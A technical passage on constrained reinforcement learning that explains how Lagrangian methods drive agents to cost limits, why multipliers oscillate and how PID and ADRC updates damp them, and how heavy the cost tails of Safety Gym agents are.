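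Trained agents are rarely optimal, so the mixing argument doesn't fully explain where they end up. The Lagrangian method also pushes them towards the limit. While the average cost is below d, the algorithm lowers λ, which reduces the penalty for risky behaviour. It stops lowering λ only when the cost reaches d or λ reaches zero, the same two cases as in complementary slackness.

Methods without such a multiplier may settle below the limit. Fan and colleagues compared their method with two of these on one Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, and the two finished with costs well below the limit. Fan and colleagues' method, which raises the cost whenever it is below d, earned the most reward. Raising the cost makes sense only when it leads to more reward. If the best policy already had a cost below d, the method would still push the agent towards d. Fan and colleagues also score agents by the distance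 between average cost and the limit, so with a limit of 25, an average cost of 26 scores the same as 24 even though it violates the limit.

### What Safety Gym found in 2019

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments, combining three robots, three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. They trained each algorithm with three random seeds in each environment and set the cost limit at d = 25. PPO and TRPO, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, did not use the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian added a cost penalty with an adjustable multiplier, and CPO calculated a new penalty at every update.

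Each agent's return was divided by PPO's so that results could be compared across environments. Its excess cost above 25 was also divided by PPO's excess, with any cost below 25 counted as zero excess.

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 |

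In an environment where PPO's average cost is 125 per episode, a score of 0.026 means that an agent exceeds the limit by 2.6 on average, and a score of 0.593 means that it exceeds the limit by 59. An agent at the limit gets the same score as one far below it, so the learning curves are needed to tell them apart. In those curves, the average cost of the Lagrangian methods generally falls to about 25 and fluctuates around it. CPO's cost stays above the limit in almost every environment, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors.

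Learning stalled for the constrained agents controlling Doggo, the four-legged robot. Unconstrained PPO trained it to walk and earn high returns, but PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. The mixing argument assumes that a policy with a higher return is available, and these agents never found one.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, the benchmark page of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives unnormalised costs for the same limit. On the easier goal task with the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 23 and PPO-Lagrangian 26, compared with 46 and 56 for the unconstrained versions. On some button tasks, the final costs were well above the limit. On velocity tasks, where a robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed threshold, many agents' final costs were well below the limit.

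PPO-Lagrangian stayed well below the cost limit of 25 on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a return of 2,946 and a cost of 3.4. Unconstrained PPO had a return of 6,922 and a cost of 919. By the mixing argument, the constrained agent could use the unconstrained policy in about one episode in 42 and still have an average cost of 25. This would raise its return by only about 94, or 3%, and each of those episodes would have a cost of around 919, a large violation that would not be visible in the average.

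### 2,480 training runs

The largest study of where Lagrangian agents end up is *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). Its March 2026 version covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four in navigation and four with speed limits. Three of the navigation tasks are the ones from Safety Gym. In the fourth, Circle, the robot earns reward for moving along a circle but must not leave a marked region (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Safety-Gymnasium*).

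For each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted average return against average cost to trace the frontier. They then chose two cost limits per task and, at each one, compared the fixed multiplier that seemed best for that limit with a simple automatic update and a PID update borrowed from industrial control. With ten seeds per setting, the experiments totaled 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

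The table gives the average cost over the last 5% of training on the navigation tasks, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Task | Limit | Fixed multiplier | Simple update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.9 ± 2.6 | 9.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 4.0 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.5 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 2.5 | 27.5 ± 2.1 |
| Button | 10 | 11.4 ± 2.1 | 7.8 ± 1.5 | 15.6 ± 4.3 |
| Push | 10 | 11.9 ± 2.4 | 8.9 ± 3.7 | 10.7 ± 2.3 |
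| Circle | 25 | 4.8 ± 3.9 | 19.9 ± 7.7 | 23.4 ± 6.6 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.5 ± 1.8 | 25.5 ± 0.6 | 30.8 ± 2.0 |
| Button | 25 | 14.1 ± 4.9 | 26.7 ± 2.3 | 24.9 ± 8.4 |
| Push | 25 | 28.1 ± 5.9 | 25.4 ± 2.4 | 20.4 ± 3.3 |

The simple update kept the cost close to each limit tested. With d = 25, the final cost was between 19.9 and 27.8 on all eight tasks, including the velocity tasks, and averaged 24.3. With fixed multipliers, the final cost ranged from 0.5 to 28 at the same limit. The PID update was less consistent than the simple one, but Spoor and colleagues tried only one configuration of it.

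An agent at the cost limit isn't necessarily optimal. On HalfCheetah with a limit of d = 25, the fixed multiplier had a higher return than the simple update (2,862 versus 2,746) and a lower cost (5 versus 22).

Spoor and colleagues' main finding is that the slope of the frontier determines how restrictive a limit is, rather than the value of d. On Circle, return falls steeply when the allowed cost drops below about 20 but changes little above that. On Button, the slope is roughly constant. The best-performing method also changed with the limit, so they recommend testing every algorithm at several limits, on both steep and flat parts of the frontier.

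Slopes are hard to compare between tasks, though. The frontiers of the velocity tasks are steeper largely because their returns are in the thousands. The measured frontiers also differ from the true ones. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve is steep below a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again beyond that. A true frontier can't become steeper as the allowed cost rises, because an agent could then get a higher return at the same cost by mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one.

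### What an average at the limit means

The agent incurs about as much cost on average as the limit allows. A designer who sets d = 25 as the highest tolerable cost should therefore expect an average of about 25, with many episodes above it. The robot that cuts through a hazard with probability 0.025 at every step exceeds 25 in about 45% of episodes. If the cost distribution is skewed, fewer episodes may exceed the limit, but they can exceed it by more.

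OmniSafe's table has an extreme example of agents using their full cost budget. Two of its methods end an episode early once the cost reaches the limit, and on several button tasks both had an average cost of 25.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00.

Whole training runs can also end up above the limit. On Hopper, with a limit of d = 25, the simple update's average cost was 24.5, but the standard deviation across seeds was 6.2. If costs were normally distributed across runs, about 47% of runs would exceed the limit. An average over ten seeds is a fair way to judge an algorithm, but a deployed robot uses the policy from a single run. In some later evaluations, even the average across runs was well above the limit.

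### Training to a stricter limit

Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter cost limit than they need to meet, but they don't test this. For Hopper, if the spread of costs stayed the same, a training limit of about 15 would bring the cost of roughly 95% of runs below 25.

The slope λ gives a first estimate of how much a safety margin reduces the return. Lowering the limit by m reduces it by at least λm, and by more if the frontier gets steeper at lower limits. The loss varies between tasks. With the simple update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the return on Goal from 22.8 to 6.6 but made no clear difference on Circle (41.8 and 42.4). *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (2024) warns that very small limits can produce agents that fail at the task altogether.

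The best evidence on margins comes from *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026). Lim and Yoo trained CPO in thousands of simulated environments at once. Each update used only ten steps from each environment, so they had to estimate the cost of a full episode from these fragments. They added a margin for error to the estimate before comparing it with the limit of 25. Most of the margin's benefit came from the part that covers sampling error, which shrinks as the number of environments grows. The averages below are over eight seeds and use costs sampled directly from the simulation.

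| Robot on the Goal task | Environments | Reward and cost without margin | Reward and cost with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2,000 | 14.6 and 27.1 | 7.6 and 13.9 |
| Point | 8,000 | 21.2 and 27.0 | 18.8 and 21.2 |
| Car | 2,000 | 25.1 and 28.6 | 18.5 and 14.4 |
| Car | 8,000 | 32.2 and 26.5 | 29.6 and 21.1 |

The margin brought every average cost from slightly above the limit to below it, but the Point robot lost 48% of its reward with 2,000 environments and 11% with 8,000. The loss was smaller with more data because the margin for error could be smaller. The margin was less reliable when a learned critic estimated the cost, since it didn't cover the critic's own errors. In that case, average costs reached 26.9 even with the margin.

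Training with a stricter limit can also reduce tail costs. Tetteh and Fleming trained agents with limits of 25, 10 and 5 on two velocity tasks and checked whether the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 25 on average. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to another standard algorithm, passed on HalfCheetah with a limit of 10 and on Hopper with a limit of 5, with zero cost in the worst tenth both times. PPO-Lagrangian passed on Hopper but failed on HalfCheetah at every limit they tried. These results come from a single seed. SAC-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah was also only 1,693, while a method that penalises predicted tail costs reached 2,868 with an equally safe tail.

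A margin is most useful against estimation error and differences between training runs. It helps less with individual bad episodes, because the agent also settles at the lower limit. With a training limit of 20 instead of 25, the delivery robot would take the short route on a third of its trips instead of half, and each of those trips would still cost 40.

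## Why does the Lagrange multiplier oscillate, and what damps it?

A stricter training limit lowers the average cost but doesn't keep it steady. In Safety Gym, the cost of Lagrangian agents fluctuates around the limit, so if training stops at a peak, the saved policy's cost is above that limit.

The fluctuation starts with the rule that sets the price λ. After each batch of episodes, the standard update is

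λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η(J_C − d))

where k counts the updates, J_C is the current policy's average cost and η is a step size. With d = 25 and η = 0.01, an average cost of 35 raises the price by 0.1. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is a running total of past violations, so it depends on the whole history of the cost.

### A price that arrives late

Let θ be the average number of times that the hazard robot cuts through a hazard in an episode. Each time earns 1 and costs 1, so the average return and the average cost both equal θ. The training algorithm increases θ − λ(θ − d) by gradient steps. If the steps are small, θ and λ change at the rates

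θ′ = 1 − λ
λ′ = η(θ − d)

They are at rest only when λ = 1 and θ = d. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

θ″ = −η(θ − d)

which also describes a weight on a spring without friction. Suppose that the cost passes 25 while λ is still zero, as it might early in training. With η = 0.01, the cost is then 25 + 10 sin(0.1t) and the price is 1 − cos(0.1t).

| Time | Cost | Price | What happens next |
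|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | Harm costs nothing, so the cost rises |
| 16 | 35 | 1 | The cost stops rising, but the price keeps going up |
| 31 | 25 | 2 | The cost is at the limit, but the high price pushes it lower |
| 47 | 15 | 1 | The cost stops falling, but the price keeps going down |
| 63 | 25 | 0 | The cycle starts again |

The Lagrange multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 25, but the policy's cost exceeds the limit half of the time.

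Training takes discrete steps, which can make the oscillation worse. If the algorithm updates θ (with a step size of 1) and λ simultaneously, each from the other's old value, the swings grow by a factor of √(1 + η) per update. For η = 0.01, they grow by about 37% per cycle until λ's floor at zero stops the growth. If the algorithm instead updates θ first and uses the new cost to update λ, the swings stay the same size.

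*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows the same pattern in DoggoButton1, a Safety Gym task in which a four-legged robot has to press buttons. With a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart. The standard multiplier update is an integral controller, which reacts only to the accumulated error, and control engineers know this lag from badly tuned controllers of that kind. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or a slow recovery from overshoot in most Safety Gym environments.

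In some tasks, diminishing returns damp the oscillation. If each further unit of cost earns less reward than the one before, θ slows down as it rises and the swings shrink. Platt and Barr (1988), whose analysis Stooke and colleagues extend, proved that the method converges when there is enough curvature of this kind. The delivery robot's return-cost frontier is a straight line between costs of 10 and 40, so it has no curvature to damp the swings.

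### Switching between two wrong policies

Oscillation has a second cause, which remains even if the agent fully adapts to each multiplier value before the next update. Suppose the courier can take only the steady route (reward 6, cost 20) or the shortcut (reward 10, average cost 25), and d = 22. The best policy takes the shortcut on 40% of trips, for an average cost of 22 and an average reward of 7.6.

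No value of the multiplier leads the courier to that policy. The shortcut earns 4 more reward and incurs 5 more cost than the steady route, so it scores higher when the multiplier is below 4/5 = 0.8 and lower when the multiplier is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, the two routes and all mixtures of them score the same. The updates below use η = 0.01 and start the multiplier at 0.785.

| Price | Best route | Average cost | Change in price |
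|---|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | Shortcut | 25 | +0.03 |
| 0.815 | Steady | 20 | −0.02 |
| 0.795 | Shortcut | 25 | +0.03 |
| 0.825 | Steady | 20 | −0.02 |
| 0.805 | Steady | 20 | −0.02 |

The multiplier is back at 0.785, and the cycle repeats. The courier uses the shortcut in two updates out of five, so the average over the cycle is the optimal mix, but each policy's cost is either 3 above the limit or 2 below it. A smaller η keeps the multiplier closer to 0.8 but doesn't make the cost any steadier.

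*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region between them. The solution is to choose with equal probability between the two moves available in each place. But with fixed multipliers on the two requirements, the agent either avoids both regions as much as it can or stays in one of them forever, except when both multipliers are exactly 1 and every policy scores the same. In the simulation, the agent's probability of staying in the first region jumped between 0 and 1. Its share of time there was never a third in any single run, although it averaged a third over all 1,000 runs.

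When the policy then learned in small steps, as it does in most practical algorithms, it kept switching, but with a delay. The multiplier for one region passed the critical value after about 382,000 runs, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000, because the agent had to relearn what to do there. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, which made the temporary violations larger.

### Adding friction

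The spring needs a term that responds to the present cost as well as to the accumulated violations. If we add β(θ − d) to the price, its rate of change becomes λ′ = η(θ − d) + βθ′, and the cost follows

θ″ + βθ′ + η(θ − d) = 0

The middle term damps the oscillation. With η = 0.01, the swings shrink by about half each cycle when β = 0.02, and the oscillation disappears entirely when β = 0.2. The added part of the multiplier falls as soon as the cost does, so the multiplier stops rising before the cost is back at the limit.

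This is the main idea of the PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues compute the price from the current violation Δ = J_C − d in this way:

1. Add Δ to the running total I, and reset I to zero if it is negative.
2. Let D be the increase in average cost since the previous update, or zero if the cost fell.
3. Set λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

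With K_P = K_D = 0, this is essentially the standard update. The integral term is needed because without it the multiplier would drop to zero whenever the cost reached the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still rising towards the limit, and step 2 ensures that this term never slows a fall in the cost.

On DoggoButton1, a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits Stooke and colleagues tried, from 50 to 200, and the return remained good. They then varied K_I over a wide range on DoggoGoal2, where the same robot must reach goals under a cost limit of 50. Without a proportional term, a larger K_I made the oscillations smaller and faster until they disappeared, as the spring equation predicts, but it also lowered the return. On DoggoButton1, a K_I of 0.1 made the multiplier swing from one extreme to the other, which left the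 agent little chance to learn the task. With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most oscillations on DoggoGoal2 fell to the noise level for any K_I above 0.0001, and returns stayed fairly high for any K_I below 0.1. On DoggoButton1, the derivative term also removed the overshoot.

Controller settings tuned for one task may not work on another. For example, multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the right multiplier ten times as large, and the controller's settings must increase with it. Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost's contribution to each policy update to match the size of the reward's. Learning curves on a simple navigation task were then almost identical for reward scales from 0.1 to 10.

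*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses another technique from control engineering, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything unknown that moves the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, as one disturbance, which it estimates and cancels. The controller follows a target r that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit d. The multiplier is set by a PID rule applied to J_C − r, with a small correction for the target's acceleration, and the algorithm sets one of its main parameters from the observed costs.

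Zhang and colleagues measured the share of training that the agents spent over the limit. The table shows this share for two simulated tasks, in which a car-like robot pushes a box and a racing car reaches goals.

| Base algorithm and task | Standard update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| TRPO, pushing | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TD3, pushing | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| PPO, racing car | 81% | 72% | 47% |
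| TRPO, racing car | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, racing car | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Across all experiments, the largest reductions were 74% in the share of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. Even with ADRC, though, the agents in the table were over the limit for 29% to 71% of training. Much of the gain comes from the moving target. In a separate test with PPO on the racing car, the agent was over the limit for 33% of training with the full method, 65% without the moving target and 79% with PID. Increasing the target's speed fivefold, from the slowest setting to the fastest, raised the share from 34% to 63%.

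The benefit can last beyond training. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, TRPO's final violation rate was 12% with ADRC and 38% with PID, and the reward was higher with ADRC. With PPO, switching from PID to ADRC cut the rate from 28% to 14% but slightly lowered the reward. It also cut the average cost from 22.4 to 16.8, so part of the improvement with PPO may be extra caution, which a stricter limit would also bring.

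Better control doesn't settle which update a designer should use, because the best update in the comparison by Spoor and colleagues changed with the cost limit. On Hopper with a limit of 25, the simple update had the highest return of the methods that met the limit, while PID slightly exceeded it. With a limit of 400, PID had the highest return, 1,713 against 1,683, but the difference was far smaller than the spread between seeds. Their single PID configuration was also very weak, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, whereas the simple update had a step size of 0.035. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of at least 0.25 for damping. Settings don't transfer exactly between implementations, but a controller this weak would respond slowly and add little damping, which may explain why its cost on the Goal task stayed so far above the limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues also report averages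 over the end of training, which don't show how much the cost swung before that.

### What a zero duality gap guarantees

For each multiplier λ ≥ 0, let D(λ) be the highest value of J_R − λ(J_C − d) over all policies. D(λ) is never lower than the best return within the limit, because a policy within the limit loses nothing from the second term. The minimum of D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on that return, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. For the courier with two routes, D is 7.9 at λ = 0.7, 7.6 at 0.8 and 7.8 at 0.9. The minimum, 7.6, equals the reward of the 40% mix, so the gap is zero.

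Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the duality gap is zero for expected-cost constraints in general, as long as rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit. The proof relies on mixing policies, which keeps the return-cost frontier from curving upwards. If a neural network can imitate every policy to within an error ε, the gap grows to at most a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ = 0.99. Paternain and colleagues concede that the usual networks don't meet this condition, because they output only the mean and perhaps the variance of an action. Such a network can't represent a policy that makes a robot swerve left or right with equal probability and never drive straight.

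The theorem justifies searching for a multiplier, but it concerns the value D(λ), not any particular policy. Paternain and colleagues also prove that a simple method of adjusting the multiplier brings D(λ) close to the best return. In the courier example, this happens when the multiplier hovers around 0.8, even though the policies keep switching. In their 2021 paper on the patrolling agent, the same four researchers explain that the policies that score best at the optimal multiplier include the optimal policy, but also others that break the limit.

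A CVaR constraint can reopen the duality gap. With a CVaR limit of d = 25 and α = 0.05, the courier's best average reward is 6.25. With a multiplier of 0.2, the steady route (reward 6, CVaR 20) and the kerb route (reward 8, CVaR 30) tie for the best score, and D(0.2) = 7. This is the minimum of D, so the gap is 0.75. If the algorithm switched evenly between the two routes, their CVaRs would average 25, but a courier that chose one of them at random before each trip would have a CVaR of 30. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is also positive for an expected-cost constraint when the agent must allow for several possible world models.

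### From the average to the last policy

Most guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover the average of all the policies from training. The agent can achieve this average by storing every policy and drawing one at random before each episode. For the courier, that gives the 40% mix, which satisfies the expected-cost constraint exactly. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that any single policy may violate the constraint badly. Developers normally deploy one policy. If the courier's designer picks one at random, there is a 40% chance that its average cost is 25 instead of 22.

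Another solution, from Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, is to train one policy that observes the current multiplier as part of its state, then keep updating the multiplier after training, while the agent works. They prove that the long-run average satisfies the constraint with probability one and that the reward is close to optimal. In a simulation with four regions to patrol, all 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement. Like any limit on an average, this constraint suits harms for which only the total matters.

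Averages look safe because violations cancel against caution. Over the courier's cycle of five updates, the differences from the limit are +3, −2, +3, −2 and −2, which add up to zero. A stricter measure counts only the violations:

Σ_k max(J_C(π_k) − d, 0)

where π_k is the policy after update k. For the courier this sum is 6 per cycle, and it grows for as long as training lasts. Stooke and colleagues score their training runs with the same kind of sum, and a proportional term lowered it in all four environments they tested, except where K_I was already large. A theoretical guarantee of this kind would have to show that the sum grows more slowly than the number of updates, so that the average violation shrinks to zero.

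That follows if the policies themselves converge to one that meets the limit, which researchers call last-iterate convergence. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) proves this for two methods that update the policy and the multiplier λ together. The first adds a bonus for randomness to the policy's objective and pulls λ slightly towards zero. In the courier example, a bonus of 0.5 times the entropy, a standard measure of randomness, makes the best response change gradually with λ instead of switching suddenly, and the best response is exactly the 40% mix when λ is 0.84.

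Pulling λ toward zero damps the oscillation but also shifts the equilibrium. If the pull has strength τ, λ stops changing when J_C − d = τλ, so the cost settles slightly above the limit d. Ding and colleagues point out that training with a suitably stricter limit can ensure that the last policy satisfies the original one.

Their second method is optimistic, which means that each step also includes the change since the previous step, on the assumption that the trend will continue. In its simplest form, the price update becomes

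λ_{k+1} = λ_k + η[Δ_k + (Δ_k − Δ_{k−1})]

where Δ_k is the violation at update k. Apart from the floor at zero, this is a PID rule with K_P = K_I = η and no derivative term. The policy update gets the same correction. *ReLOAD* (2023) proves last-iterate convergence for optimistic updates too, and reports that training at the optimal fixed price failed to match its performance.

These guarantees can require a lot of computation. According to Lu and colleagues, the number of policy updates in Ding and colleagues' first method grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the permitted error in return and cost, so halving the error takes 64 times as many updates. The second method's error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per update, but the rate depends on constants that may be arbitrarily bad. A 2024 result by Müller and colleagues for episodes of fixed length has a rate of 1/ε¹⁰. Lu and colleagues' method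 has a rate of about 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates, and it does not need the common assumption that every state is a possible starting state. In their test on a problem with two actions, an earlier Lagrangian method oscillated, while theirs converged to the optimum without violating the constraints.

Lu and colleagues' proofs cover policies stored as tables and a simple class of policies built from fixed features. They do not cover deep networks such as those in Safety Gym, so designers who train such networks still have to measure the cost of the policy they intend to deploy.

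## How heavy are the tails of trained agents, and do tail-aware methods shrink them?

Most benchmarks report only a trained policy's average cost, but Tetteh and Fleming also measured the tail. They took policies trained with five standard algorithms under a limit of 25 on expected cost, ran each for 100 new episodes and averaged the costs of the ten costliest. They call a policy tail-safe if this average, the CVaR for α = 0.1, is also at most 25.

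The simple robot's three tasks were the goal task (PointGoal1), a harder version of it (PointGoal2) and the button task (PointButton1). FOCOPS is another standard algorithm that limits expected cost. Each row is an average of one to four training runs.

| Algorithm | Task | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
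| FOCOPS | PointGoal1 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| FOCOPS | PointButton1 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointButton1 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 |

The worst tenth of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Only CPO met the limit on average but exceeded it in the tail. Its worst tenth of episodes produced almost three quarters of its total cost, and its other episodes cost less than 6 on average. It also earned very little reward. The agents in the other eight rows exceeded the limit on average too, so checking the mean alone would have ruled them out.

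### Why the averages were already too high

Lagrangian agents in other studies settled close to the cost limit. The three high-return agents in the table had costs of 47 to 52, which look more like those of the unconstrained agents in OmniSafe's benchmark, so the constraint may have hardly affected them.

Short training is a likely reason. Tetteh and Fleming trained for only a million steps, or about 1,000 full episodes, compared with 35 million steps for Spoor and colleagues, so the multiplier and the policy had little time to adjust. Tetteh and Fleming also tested only the final policy of each run, which may come from a peak in the oscillation. Averaging over the end of training partly cancels the peaks and troughs.

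The way the agent chose its actions may matter too. During training, these policies sample actions from a distribution, and the multiplier adjusts to the resulting costs. In the test, the robot always took the mean action, which is a slightly different policy. This can't be the whole explanation, because Keswani and colleagues also tested without random actions and found an average cost of 20 for SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, compared with 48 here. Their agent also had a lower return, 15 compared with 25.

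### Timid agents with heavy tails

The ratio of the worst tenth's mean cost to the overall mean cost is a fairer way to compare agents with different average costs. For nonnegative costs, it can't exceed 10. It was between 2.3 and 2.6 for the three high-return agents on PointGoal1, 7 for CPO, and 9 for SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, which earned no reward.

The most extreme case was PointPush1, the box-pushing task. An agent trained with Tetteh and Fleming's own method had an average cost of 20 across all episodes and 204 across the worst tenth, so practically all of its cost came from one episode in ten. (The second figure is more than ten times the first only because of rounding.) SAC-Lagrangian's averages were 8 and 76. Both agents' returns were about zero.

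A robot that barely moves incurs no cost in most episodes, but if it drifts into a hazard and stops there, it can keep incurring cost for hundreds of steps. This would explain why the agents that did least had the heaviest tails relative to their means. Tetteh and Fleming don't test this explanation, but their plots of cost over time fit it, because violations in the worst navigation episodes built up over much of the episode.

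### Four kinds of stricter constraint

Tetteh and Fleming next tried to bring the tail within the limit on PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They made 38 training runs with four families of methods:

- In 13 runs, a critic predicted whether the robot could still avoid a violation. In some of these, the agent maximised return where it could and minimised danger everywhere else.
- In 4 runs, the policy observed its unspent budget, as in Sauté RL, and received a penalty instead of reward after overspending.
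- In 12 runs, the multiplier responded to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of to the average cost.
- In 9 runs, a quantile critic estimated the tail cost of each action, and the policy paid a penalty for it.

All four families of methods failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, the return fell towards zero, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. None of the 17 trained policies tested on PointGoal1 was tail-safe. On PointButton1, the return was near zero with both the tail-driven multiplier and the quantile critic, and the cost in the worst tenth of episodes was between 200 and 420.

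SAC-Lagrangian had a return of 25 and a worst-tenth cost of 116, so the stricter methods lost return without improving the tail. A robot that parked in a clear spot on PointGoal1 would earn nothing but would also have no cost. The task therefore doesn't force an agent with a return near zero to have a tail of 130, so the training must be at least part of the cause.

Some of the methods also had little data on the tail. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so a multiplier that tracks it is updated from one number. Each configuration also had only one training run.

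### Tail-safe runners

The results were much better on the velocity tasks, in which a robot runs under a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming compared three other methods with their own, OQ-SAC, which uses a quantile cost critic, optimistic exploration and a fixed multiplier for each task. Each cell below gives the return and then the cost of the worst tenth, averaged over three training runs (five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d). A tick means every run was tail-safe.

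| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 / 0 ✓ | 3,255 / 597 | 3,146 / 581 | 2,756 / 0 ✓ |
| Ant | 2,656 / 0.9 ✓ | 2,909 / 6.1 ✓ | 171 / 15 | −683 / 4.5 ✓ |
| Hopper | 877 / 1.0 ✓ | 1,164 / 97 | 517 / 18 | 1,016 / 180 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 / 10.7 | 1,273 / 6.8 ✓ | 551 / 54 | 481 / 34 |

OQ-SAC missed the standard on Walker2d because one of its five runs had a worst tenth of 28.3. Its tail penalty was not essential on HalfCheetah and Hopper. When Tetteh and Fleming replaced it with a penalty on average cost, the agents were still tail-safe on both tasks, with returns of 2,948 and 1,246 respectively. Ordinary Lagrangian agents trained to stricter average limits (10 and 5, with one seed each) could also be tail-safe on these two tasks.

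These agents avoided a heavy tail while using only part of their allowance. Every method with a tick had an average cost below 5. The worst tenth can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees a safe tail. The fixed multipliers, from 20 to 30, kept costs this low because they don't fall when the cost is below the limit. But Tetteh and Fleming had to choose them separately for each task, which a constraint is supposed to make unnecessary.

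The speed limit also lets a runner stay just below the threshold at every step and still earn most of the reward available within the limit. The runner does give up the reward for going faster, and OmniSafe's unconstrained PPO agent earned more than twice as much on HalfCheetah. When Tetteh and Fleming say that the tail is controllable "at held return", they mean that a tail-safe policy earns about as much as another policy they tested that had a heavier tail, and that other policy may itself be constrained.

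### Do safe, rewarding episodes explain the difference?

Tetteh and Fleming argue that a tail is controllable when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. They ran 200 episodes for selected OQ-SAC policies. On HalfCheetah, all episodes stayed within the limit, with a median return of 2,931. On Walker2d, 99.5% stayed within it, with a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7% of the total.

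Much of this follows from the definition of a safe tail. If the ten worst episodes out of 100 have an average cost of at most 25, at least one of the ten has a cost of at most 25, and so do the other 90. A tail-safe policy therefore has at least 91 safe episodes out of 100. If its average return is also high, most of that return normally comes from those episodes. Counting them in a finished policy describes success well, but it doesn't explain why one task allows it and another doesn't. To explain that, we would need to know how often safe, rewarding episodes are possible in the task, regardless of which policy training found.

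A small experiment comes closer. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1 and trained one agent for each number.

| Hazards | Return | Share of episodes within 25 | Return in those episodes | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 41 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 177 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397 |

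As the number of hazards rose from one to four to eight, the return hardly changed but the tail grew, so safe episodes became rarer without becoming less rewarding. The agent with two hazards didn't learn the task. It stayed within the limit in 94% of episodes, but the other 6% must have had an average cost of at least 177.

None of the five agents was tail-safe, including the one with only a single hazard to avoid. The multiplier was 0.06 throughout, so training did not penalize an agent more heavily when its tail was over the limit. A higher multiplier might have made the single-hazard agent tail-safe.

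A more basic weakness of the main comparison is that the tail was controlled in every running task and in no navigation task, so any other difference between the two groups could be the cause. Most results come from three training runs, and each tail estimate comes from ten episodes. One episode with a cost of 1,000 instead of 0 would raise such an estimate by up to 100.

### Navigation tasks with lighter tails

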